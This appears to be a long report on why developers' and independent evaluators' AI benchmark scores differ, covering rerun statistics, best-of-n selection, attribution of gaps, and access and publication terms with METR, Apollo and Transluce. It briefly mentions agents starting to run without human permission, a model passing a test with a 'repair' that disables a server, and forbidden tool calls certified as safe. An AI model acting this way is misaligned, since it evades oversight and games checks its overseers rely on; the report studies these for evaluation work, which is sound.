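The direction of the changes matters more than their number. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used scaffolds and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard programming tasks, switching scaffolds changed the results of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. An unchanged rerun could therefore change the results of 12 of the 94 tasks in the example, but it would usually change about as many in each direction. A split at least as lopsided as 10 to 2 would occur only about 4%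 of the time.

### Why repeated runs help

Wang distinguishes two sources of chance variation. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. Rerunning a benchmark reduces only prediction noise. But if two identical setups use the same questions, only prediction noise can make their scores differ, so repeated runs are particularly useful in a dispute.

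Wang calculates that two scores near 50% on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, must differ by about 11 points to be significant if each side runs the test once and compares only the averages. Pairing the results and averaging many runs lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

A related formula helps testers decide how many runs to pay for. In Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the smallest gap that a paired test will detect 80% of the time is

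*2.8 × √((ω² + 2σ² / K) / n)*

Here *K* is the number of attempts per question, and σ² is the variance of repeated answers to one question. The term ω² measures how much the difference between the two models' success rates varies from question to question. With Miller's illustrative values of 1/9 for ω² and 1/6 for σ², a test of 198 questions can detect a gap of about 13 points with one attempt per question and about 7.5 points with ten. Unlimited attempts would lower this only to 6.6 points, because more attempts don't reduce ω². The questions that are hard for one setup of a model should overlap more with those that are hard for another setup of it than with those that are hard for a different model, so ω² and this limit are probably lower in a dispute over one model.

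However, ten runs of 198 questions don't give 1,980 independent results, because the ten answers to each question are related. A tester should average the ten scores for each question, then calculate the standard error from the 198 averages.

### Related questions and hidden differences

The same problem arises when a benchmark's questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong, so the test provides less independent evidence than 9,622 unrelated questions would. When Miller allowed for this with real results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. If two independent scores each had the larger standard error, a 3-point gap between them would be 1.6 standard errors of the difference, instead of almost 5 with the smaller one.

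A large benchmark can also have very few questions at the difficulty level that matters. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's suite had only 14 tasks that took humans between one and four hours, the range in which the best models' time horizons fell during most of 2025. A score of 50% on 14 tasks has a standard error of 13 percentage points. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so another evaluator could have published a time horizon twice as long as METR's without contradicting it.

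Adding questions to a benchmark doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of prompt, temperature and grader. In simulations, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that ordinary confidence intervals miss the true value more often as a benchmark grows, because the intervals narrow while this error stays the same size. With enough questions, even a trivial difference in wording can produce a statistically significant gap, so a gap that isn't due to luck may still be too small to matter.

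### How often developers and evaluators disagree

Epoch's study of developers' GPQA scores gives some idea of how common conflicts are. Epoch AI took each developer's best model among those it had tested itself, and divided the gap between the two scores by the standard error of its own:

| Model | Reported score | Epoch's score | Epoch's standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
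| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 | −1.00 |

None of the gaps is close to significant. Even Llama 4 Maverick, the subject of the dispute over Meta's arena rating, did about as well in Epoch's test as Meta had reported.

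The method treats Epoch's score as the true average and ignores random error in the developer's score. Accounting for that error would make every gap less significant, so it wouldn't change the finding. But the study can't prove that the scores are equal. A gap had to exceed about 4 to 6 points, depending on the model, to count as significant, so a developer could have exaggerated by 3 points without Epoch noticing. A paired test could have detected smaller gaps, but it would have required the developers' results for each question.

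Leaving out Mistral's figure, which came from an outside evaluator that the company endorsed, developers reported seven scores themselves. Six were higher than Epoch's, and the average gap across the seven was 1.1 points. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that developers' scores are biased upward.

The study covers eight models and one simple benchmark. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) found larger differences in a much broader survey, *Evaluation Cards*, which collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so nobody could have noticed a conflict. Among the rest, 7.2% had scores from different parties that diverged by more than 5%. But of the 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported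 on the same metric, 94 diverged by more than 5%.

These rates depend heavily on which results count as comparable, and chance alone can produce differences above the 5% threshold. On a test the size of GPQA-Diamond, two independent scores from a model that averages 80% would differ by 5 points or more about one time in five. Together, the two studies suggest that real conflicts are uncommon on simple question-and-answer tests. They are probably more common on other kinds of tests, but most published scores have no second score to compare them with.

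### Picking the best run

All these tests assume that each side published whatever score it got. A developer might instead run the same setup six times and publish the highest score. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest of six will on average be 1.27 standard deviations above the true mean. The figure is 0.56 for the best of two runs and 1.87 for the best of twenty.

On SWE-bench Verified, the standard deviation between identical runs is often 1.5 points or more. With that much variation, a developer that published the best of six runs would report a score about 2 points too high on average, and an evaluator who ran the same setup once would seem to contradict it. The developer can avoid this by publishing the average of all six runs. If it used the six runs to choose between settings, it can run the chosen setting once more and publish only the new score.

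When the candidates aren't identical, choosing the highest-rated one could bring a real improvement as well as some luck. To show how developers could benefit from private testing on the arena website, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) compared two versions of Aya-Vision-32B that had both looked strong in internal tests. One received a rating of 1097 and the other 1059.

The top score on a leaderboard is also a selected result, even if every developer submits one honest score. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much a lucky draw of questions had raised the leading score on each of 14 benchmarks. The estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a benchmark of only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimate was 0.9 points, which is larger than 7 of the 13 increases in that benchmark's record during 2025. An evaluator who tests a record-holder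 on new tasks of the same kind should therefore expect a slightly lower score.

People tend to dispute the largest gaps because those are the ones they notice. If a developer and an evaluator compare scores on 20 independent benchmarks with no true difference on any of them, the chance that at least one gap will look significant at the 5% level is 64%. Repeating the benchmark that shows the gap is an easy way to check whether the gap is real.

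### Splitting a gap between two causes

Once the two sides have ruled out chance, they can look for the cause by changing one factor at a time. Suppose the evaluator gets 40% and the developer 60%, and their setups differ only in the scaffold and the checkpoint. Two additional runs complete the table:

| | Evaluator's scaffold | Developer's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's checkpoint | 40% | 55% |
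| Developer's checkpoint | 42% | 60% |

Changing the scaffold in the evaluator's setup adds 15 points, and then changing the checkpoint adds 5. In the opposite order, the checkpoint adds 2 points and the scaffold adds 18. Both orders account for the full 20-point gap, but the scaffold's share depends on which change is made first.

The shares differ because the factors interact, as scaffold and reasoning effort did for GPT-6 Astra. The two changes add 15 and 2 points when made separately, or 17 in total, but 20 when made together. The extra 3 points appear only when the developer's checkpoint runs in the developer's scaffold.

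Banks have the same problem when they need to explain why this year's forecast of loan losses differs from last year's. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, recommend averaging each factor's contribution over every possible order. This average is called the Shapley value. In the example it gives

*scaffold: (15 + 18) / 2 = 16.5 points*

*checkpoint: (5 + 2) / 2 = 3.5 points*

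The two shares always add up to the whole gap, and neither side can improve its case by choosing a convenient order. But splitting the 3 shared points equally is only a convention, so a report should give all four scores as well as the averages, particularly if the interaction is large.

If each of the four scores came from one attempt at 200 tasks, and we treat the scores as independent, each share also has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The scaffold's 16.5 points would clearly exceed chance, but the checkpoint's 3.5 could be chance. The 3-point interaction has a standard error of 7 points, so it could easily be chance too, and arguing over whether the scaffold's share is 15 or 18 would be pointless. A paired analysis would usually be more precise.

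### When there are too many combinations

Computing a full set of Shapley values for *k* factors requires 2^k − 2 runs beyond the original two. That is 2 more runs for two factors, 6 for three, and 62 for the six possible causes in the opening example. A run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with the provider scaffold cost roughly $20,000. At that price, 62 runs would cost over $1.2 million.

Grouping the factors reduces the number of runs. If the two sides sort six factors into three pairs and complete one pair before starting the next, they need at most 30 additional runs instead of 62. The shares then depend partly on the grouping, so Mei and Lin advise choosing the groups before seeing any results. Some combinations may be impossible to run, for instance if the developer's scaffold needs a feature that the older checkpoint doesn't support. The two sides should then treat the scaffold and checkpoint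 as one factor.

Most testers can do only a few runs, so they get only a partial answer. With one more run, the evaluator in the example could report that using the developer's scaffold in its own setup added 15 of the 20 points. The remaining 5 points would come from the checkpoint or from its interaction with the scaffold, but the evaluator couldn't say how much came from each. If the developer refuses to share its scaffold or its checkpoint, the evaluator may be unable to do even this, in which case it can report only that the cause is unknown.

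### Which run to buy first

An unchanged rerun should come first, because without it nobody can tell whether a later swap had any effect. After that, the scaffold is usually the best thing to swap first on tests where the model uses tools. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites SWE-bench Pro scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined models that appear on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with at least two scaffolds, and found a median difference of 15.6 points between a model's best and worst results. For repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold, the median difference was 5.4 points.

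Leaderboard results probably exaggerate the scaffold's effect, because different teams submitted them at different times. Three submissions with the same model and the same named scaffold solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 problems. Liu and Han found much smaller effects under more controlled conditions. In eight of twelve comparisons between scaffolds on about 450 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points.

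The exceptions in Liu and Han's results show why the two sides have to test the disputed model itself. The OpenCode scaffold scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B, but 14 points above one of them, mini-SWE-agent, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks.

In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) estimated how much of the variation in programming agents' ability comes from the model, the scaffold and their particular combination. Where the data could best separate them, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%. These shares don't establish that the model version should be swapped before the scaffold. Bulut compared different models, and two checkpoints of one model usually differ much less, so a checkpoint swap may not explain more of a dispute than a scaffold swap. The small share for combinations is more useful, because if interactions are usually modest, a single swap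 in one order will often come close to the average over both orders. The estimates are uncertain, however, because they rest on only 35 runs.

For simple question-and-answer tests, the scaffold is rarely worth testing first, since it does little more than pass on the question. The two sides should look first at refusals, fallbacks and the host, which may already be recorded in the logs. A checkpoint swap is the better first experiment if the developer has confirmed that the versions differ and the scaffolds are nearly the same.

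The number of tasks in each run matters as much as the choice of factor to test. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks detects a 12-point difference only about half the time, while one on 445 tasks detects a difference of about 5 points four times in five. An evaluator with money for 450 attempts will therefore usually learn more from using them all to test one scaffold swap than from testing ten swaps on 45 tasks each.

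## Agreeing on access and publication before testing

Reconciling two scores after publication mostly means finding out what each side did. The developer and the evaluator can avoid much of this work by settling eight points in writing before the first run:

| Point to settle | Dispute it prevents | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact checkpoint, with an identifier or hash | Whether the tested model is the released one, as with Llama 4 Maverick | It can't switch versions without telling the evaluator |
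| Safeguards on, off or both | Whether a low score comes from the model or its classifiers, as with Claude Fable 5 | Outsiders can use a version that answers dangerous requests |
| Access to reasoning text | Whether the model solved a task honestly | Competitors could train on the text if it leaked |
| Testing time | Whether the evaluator had time to find the model's best performance | A later release, or tests of an unfinished model |
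| Token budget | Whether more computing power would have raised the score | Computing power it could have sold |
| Help with the scaffold | Whether the scaffold lacked a feature the model needs, as with GPT-5.6 Sol | Staff time, and perhaps trade secrets |
| Retesting after changes | Whether old results still apply | Another round of access and computing power |
| Who may publish what | Whether anyone suppressed or softened a result | It can't stop bad news |

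Naming the checkpoint is easy, but giving evaluators enough time to test it is harder. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR had less time to test OpenAI's o3 than o1, and expected that more elicitation effort would have produced higher scores. An agreement can set a minimum testing period and let the evaluator report if the developer gave it less.

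A retesting clause has to define what counts as a change. When Claude Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, its score on one software benchmark fell by almost 11 points. A clause that covered only new weights would not have required a retest.

### The terms of one METR test

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 under a non-disclosure agreement and described many of the terms in its report. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes.

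The API that METR used couldn't return several candidate answers to one request, so METR's scaffold needed more tokens for each action. METR allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget until then. Tokens beyond the first 5 million helped only modestly, so a larger budget probably wouldn't have changed the result. If METR and the developer had copied a budget from an older agreement, they might have cut the test short. Developers and evaluators can avoid this by agreeing to raise the budget until the score levels off, up to a maximum cost.

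METR also tried OpenAI's own Codex scaffold and got a time horizon of less than an hour. The tasks weren't exactly the same, but the difference in time horizon was large enough that METR probably hadn't held the model back by not using Codex.

OpenAI also assured METR that it hadn't artificially suppressed relevant abilities, had shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically, and knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. Such assurances are still useful because a developer that has measured a much higher score must either tell the evaluator before publication or make a false statement. If OpenAI had reviewed ARC Prize's setup and given a similar assurance, the two sides might have found the missing settings before ARC Prize published Sol's 7.8%.

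### How publication terms shape the public record

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR disclosed this at the top of the report, but readers still can't tell how it would have read without this requirement.

A right to block reports can also distort the public record as a whole. Suppose evaluators finish ten tests of a company's models, three with alarming results, and the company blocks two of those. The public then sees one alarming result in eight instead of three in ten, although every published report is accurate.

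Redactions do less harm if the evaluator can describe them. METR's Lucas Sato listed what METR had removed from its report on GPT-5: details of OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato added that none of this affected the conclusions.

METR had more freedom in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, which examined whether the companies' internal AI agents could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that the companies had no right to approve the public report. But a company could withdraw unannounced before approving the use of its non-public information, so readers can't know whether another company took part and left. The companies could also redact information about themselves, and METR mentioned redactions only when it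 considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a six-person team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to the team's reports but can't veto them, as Boero (2026) also notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

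METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report under different publication terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it, although Anthropic redacted nothing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed two weeks later, under terms that let Anthropic redact only non-public information. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

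A right to redact only non-public information can still cover a lot, because most of what an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know what is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning.

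A committee of the British parliament asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the information could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding the report made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. An agreement made before testing could prevent this kind of dispute by naming who may read the unredacted report.

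In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

The most detailed public terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce gets six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw reasoning. It will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how those refusals affected its conclusions. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, so the public wouldn't see its evidence if it disagreed with OpenAI about one.

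*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a rule in Apollo's terms about conversations with OpenAI staff. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so. The rule protects against an employee's honest mistake, but it also gives OpenAI some control over unwelcome information. However, OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

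### Confidentiality, security and dependence

Developers have good reasons to want some control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic argues that safety evidence can help malicious actors and reveal commercially sensitive details about training. If publication helped competitors build powerful models faster, it could increase the risks that the evaluation was meant to reduce. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over evaluators' publications because they worried about trade secrets, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

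Every evaluator with access is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and probed its systems in May, when they tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. To protect confidential information, METR (2026) sorts it into six levels, and only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss under a codename.

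Developers also know their models best and can spot mistakes that an evaluator would miss. METR sent a draft to the four companies in its pilot, then made small corrections and added information based on their comments.

These are good arguments for letting a developer read a draft and remove specific secrets, but they don't justify a veto over the whole report, which would also let the developer block the parts that contain no secrets.

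The main argument against company control is that evaluators already depend on the companies they test. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected the pilot. This was part of why it offered the silent exit and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but an evaluator that avoids comparisons will be less useful to anyone who wants to know whose capability claims are accurate.

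Refusing payment removes only some of this dependence. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments and model evaluations, but companies supply the access and tokens it needs. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. By contrast, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, and that the company says pooled or government funding would be better. A fixed access period that the company can't shorten after bad news would also help.

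### Access without evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that evaluators' access produces useful results. An evaluator could spend months inside a company and still be unable to support a claim if it saw the wrong checkpoint or if the company never stated the claim precisely.

Cotra (2026) raises the second problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies rarely make structured, standardised claims about safety that outsiders could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so the public has to rely on the evaluator's private judgment. Benchmark scores are easier to check if both sides agree on the model, tasks and settings.

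OpenAI's pilot soon led to a dispute over how much access assessors had. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised employee-like access in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

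In November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described a four-month study in which a team of six would examine training, evaluations and internal use. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that by early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI had reduced the scope to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

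Without the full agreement, outsiders can't tell who is right. But in its announcement, OpenAI had offered "selected" models, checkpoints and training data for the first stage, without specifying how many it would provide or who would choose them. Attaching a list of named checkpoints and records to the agreement would have made a disagreement like this much less likely. Apollo's right to describe its working conditions publicly is also valuable, because under a stricter confidentiality agreement the public might have learned only that Apollo had found nothing.

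### A procedure for disagreements

Suppose the evaluator in the opening example is about to publish its result of 61%, while the developer's result is 78%. The evaluator first sends the developer its draft and the item-level record, including the log of model switches. Under their agreement, the developer has ten business days to identify factual errors and provide evidence of them.

The developer finds that a fallback model answered nine of the tasks, including task 41. The evaluator checks its logs, agrees, and adds a score for the tasks that the tested model completed without the fallback. The developer also objects that one attempt at medium effort understates what the model can do. This is a disagreement about method, so the evaluator keeps its result and prints the developer's reply beside it. If the developer doesn't answer within ten days, the evaluator publishes anyway.

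METR's pilot came close to this procedure. The companies received the draft one week before the planned publication date, as a notice rather than a request for approval. METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It published both the original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's revisions, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see what changed after the discussion (METR, 2026).

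Each redaction should be marked where it occurs, with a note on what kind of information was removed and whether the conclusion depends on it. If a company disputes the wording of that note, someone has to settle the disagreement. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the foundation's safety committee. That is better than having no way to appeal, but someone both sides chose in advance would be more independent.

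Time to correct errors is different from time to fix a security problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix the problems assessors find before the findings are published. This is reasonable if the evaluator has found a way past the safeguards, because publishing the method could help attackers. A mathematics score gives attackers nothing to use, so a company shouldn't be able to delay publishing it on these grounds.

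### What companies do with the findings

Publication doesn't guarantee that a company will act. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. Companies gave no specific and proportionate public response to 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of 211 adverse findings, and only one of these cases involved binding action.

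The 86% probably overstates how often companies did nothing. The study counted a response only if the company publicly described a specific measure, such as a model change or new safeguard, and explicitly linked it to the finding. A company that quietly fixed a problem would count as not having responded. Still, outsiders can't verify a quiet fix, and later evaluators won't know that the model or its safeguards have changed.

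An agreement can deal with this by requiring the developer to state, by a fixed date, what it changed in response to each serious finding, what it decided not to change, and why. The evaluator can then rerun the relevant tests. The Belfer Center similarly recommends formal mechanisms for response, verification and follow-up, modelled on oversight in industries such as food, drugs and finance.

### Legal duties and voluntary promises

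The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed rules. The code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its 2025 text requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models, in addition to internal tests. A developer is exempt if it can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and didn't find one.

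After release, signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version, its reasoning text where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They can't train on the evaluators' test inputs without permission. They also can't delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days after learning of it, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because disclosure would materially increase the risk. These rules cover several of the eight points in the table, but words such as "adequate" leave room for disputes about how much access is enough.

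California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, to report how far outside evaluators were involved. It doesn't require an outside evaluation. Developers can redact what they publish for reasons such as trade secrets and security, but they have to keep the original for five years and, as far as those reasons permit, describe what kind of information they removed and why. Evaluators could copy this redaction rule into their agreements with developers.

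In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic describes one of them as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. In October, Anthropic was working with METR, Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, and was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models.

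A developer can pledge to work with an auditor without agreeing on what the auditor may test or publish. OpenAI says its November pilots meet its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, even though the pilots fall short of Altman's earlier promise. In September, Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Until such standards exist, each evaluator has to negotiate these terms with the company it is about to test.

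## Keeping records that let others rebuild a result

Anyone who wants to check a score later needs a record of what the developer and evaluator did, as well as their agreement on what they intended to do. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi tried to explain two conflicting SWE-bench Verified scores, they couldn't easily tell which version of the official scaffold one report had used, because the scaffold's version label had since moved to newer code.

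### Rerunning, reproducing and rescoring

People call a result "reproducible" when it passes any of several checks, which need different records:

| Check | What someone does | Records needed | What a matching score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Runs the original code again with the same model, tasks and settings | Code, computing environment, exact settings, access to the same model | The score wasn't a lucky run |
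| Independent reproduction | Builds a new setup from the written description | A full description of the tasks, model, settings and scoring | The score doesn't depend on a fault in the original software |
| Rescoring | Marks the saved outputs again | Outputs, correct answers, and the marking program or grader | The original marking followed the stated rule |

A rerun repeats any mistake in the original software. If the program that marks task 41 accepts a "repair" that switches off half the web server, it will accept the same repair in every rerun. A team that writes its own marking program would probably notice the problem, but if it gets a different score, it has to search through every difference between the two setups to find out why. When a rerun gives a different score, there are far fewer possible causes to check.

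Rescoring saved outputs is the cheapest check, and it still works after the developer has withdrawn the model. Masters and colleagues cite estimates that the total cost of frontier evaluations has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, so discarded outputs are expensive to replace. Researchers can also use saved outputs to answer questions that the original testers didn't ask. When Masters and colleagues reanalysed the public records of GAP, a study of how safely agents use tools, they found that 20.6% of the responses GAP had certified as safe included forbidden tool calls.

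### How much to share

More detailed evidence can settle more disputes, but it also exposes more:

| Shared evidence | Disputes it can settle | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Average score and number of tasks | Whether chance could explain the gap | Almost nothing |
| Result for each task | Whether omitted tasks, failed runs or the averaging method explain the gap | Which tasks the model fails |
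| Full transcripts | Whether the model cheated, or the scaffold dropped information | Private questions, reasoning text, attack methods |
| Runnable code and environment | Whether the result repeats, and which part of the setup causes the gap | The scaffold, and sometimes the answers |

Most evaluators could publish the result for each task at little risk. In the opening example, this would be a list of 100 lines, with labels such as "task 41" that don't reveal the questions. The list is enough for a paired test.

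Transcripts need more care, because a transcript of task 41 contains the request that crashes the server, and transcripts from a private benchmark contain its questions. Some evaluators also don't have the model's reasoning. In its provider scaffold, ARC Prize sends Astra's earlier reasoning back to OpenAI in a form that ARC Prize can't read, so it can't publish that part of the record. Canadian government guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, advises evaluators to withhold details that could enable misuse, compromise safety or make the test less valid.

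Under the format that Masters and colleagues propose, an evaluator that withholds something states what it left out and why. Each published record also has a label: full trace, redacted trace, gated trace (which only approved people can read), derived view, or metadata only. In the opening example, the evaluator could publish all 100 results, let approved researchers read the transcripts, and redact the request that crashes the server.

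### What the published standards ask for

Three recent proposals are detailed enough to compare field by field. Masters and colleagues' "rollout card" is a package of saved runs, Moghadasi and Ghaderi's schema is a form for scoring papers, and OpenAI's guidance from May 2026 is a list of what outside evaluators should report.

| Field | Masters and colleagues | Moghadasi and Ghaderi | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
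| Claim | No separate field | No separate field | Comparison, limit of ability, or test of safeguards |
| Tasks | Each task and its environment | Benchmark version, subset, grader version | Enough detail to show which skills the test covers |
| Model and settings | Stored with each run | Model, sampling settings, seed, date, rule for combining attempts | Model, reasoning setting, safeguards |
| Scaffold | Every action, message and tool result | Version, prompt, tools, stopping rule, environment | Scaffold, tools, and how they help the model |
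| Budget | Time taken by each step | Tokens, tool calls, time, dollars | Turns, tokens, attempts, time, cost |
| Failures | Status of every run, and what the score leaves out | Number of failures of each type | Refusals, cheating, contamination, and their effect on the score |
| Transcripts | Included, or labelled as withheld | Not required | Not required |

Only OpenAI's list has an entry for safeguards. An evaluator could fill in every field of Moghadasi and Ghaderi's schema and still publish a Claude Fable 5 score that included answers from Opus 4.8, the fallback model, because a task that Opus 4.8 solved wouldn't count as a failure.

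The rollout card is the only one of the three that requires the runs themselves. It includes a "drops manifest", a list of the data left out of a score. Masters and colleagues audited 50 code repositories and found 31 cases in which the software dropped failed runs without showing how many, 11 in which it included serious failures in the score without reporting them, and 9 in which it logged the failures, but not beside the result.

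Moghadasi and Ghaderi give each field 0, 0.5 or 1. A full score means a competent reader could attempt to repeat the run, whether or not the test was well designed. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older tests such as MMLU averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models, and none gave a digest, which is a hash that identifies the exact computing environment. Several gave a version label instead, but someone can later assign the same label to different software. All twelve papers introduced benchmarks, so later reports that use those benchmarks may disclose more.

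There is little evidence that anyone follows these proposals. Masters and colleagues released 21 example packages, but made them with their own software. Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe their audit as a pilot. OpenAI makes its list subject to security and confidentiality concerns. Its launch material for Astra, released just over three months after the list, drew criticism for leaving out basic details.

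STREAM, a standard for developers' model reports, is more specific but narrower. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting. Version 1 covers only tests of chemical and biological abilities. Two months later, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three model reports with the criteria, but developers had published all three before STREAM existed, so the comparison can't show whether the standard has changed reporting.

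NIST published a draft of its guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft groups voluntary practices into setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March. Researchers at Princeton asked for more emphasis on reliability, since a model that performs well on average may still give inconsistent results. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science was still citing the initial draft in its own guidance.

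### Recording who ran the test

AEF-1 deals mainly with the evaluator's independence, access and openness. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs, published it in December 2025 as a standard with a checklist, according to Transluce's *Governance*. METR staff contributed to both AEF-1 and STREAM, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). METR has since used the AEF-1 checklist in at least two of its reports, so there is better evidence of adoption for AEF-1 than for the other standards.

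However, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the checklist includes a question about whether staff on the evaluation work for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time, but none about recent jobs or pending offers. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, was discussing a job with the company, and METR could still correctly answer "No". METR disclosed the talks in the disclosures section of its report, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them, but the checklist didn't require it to.

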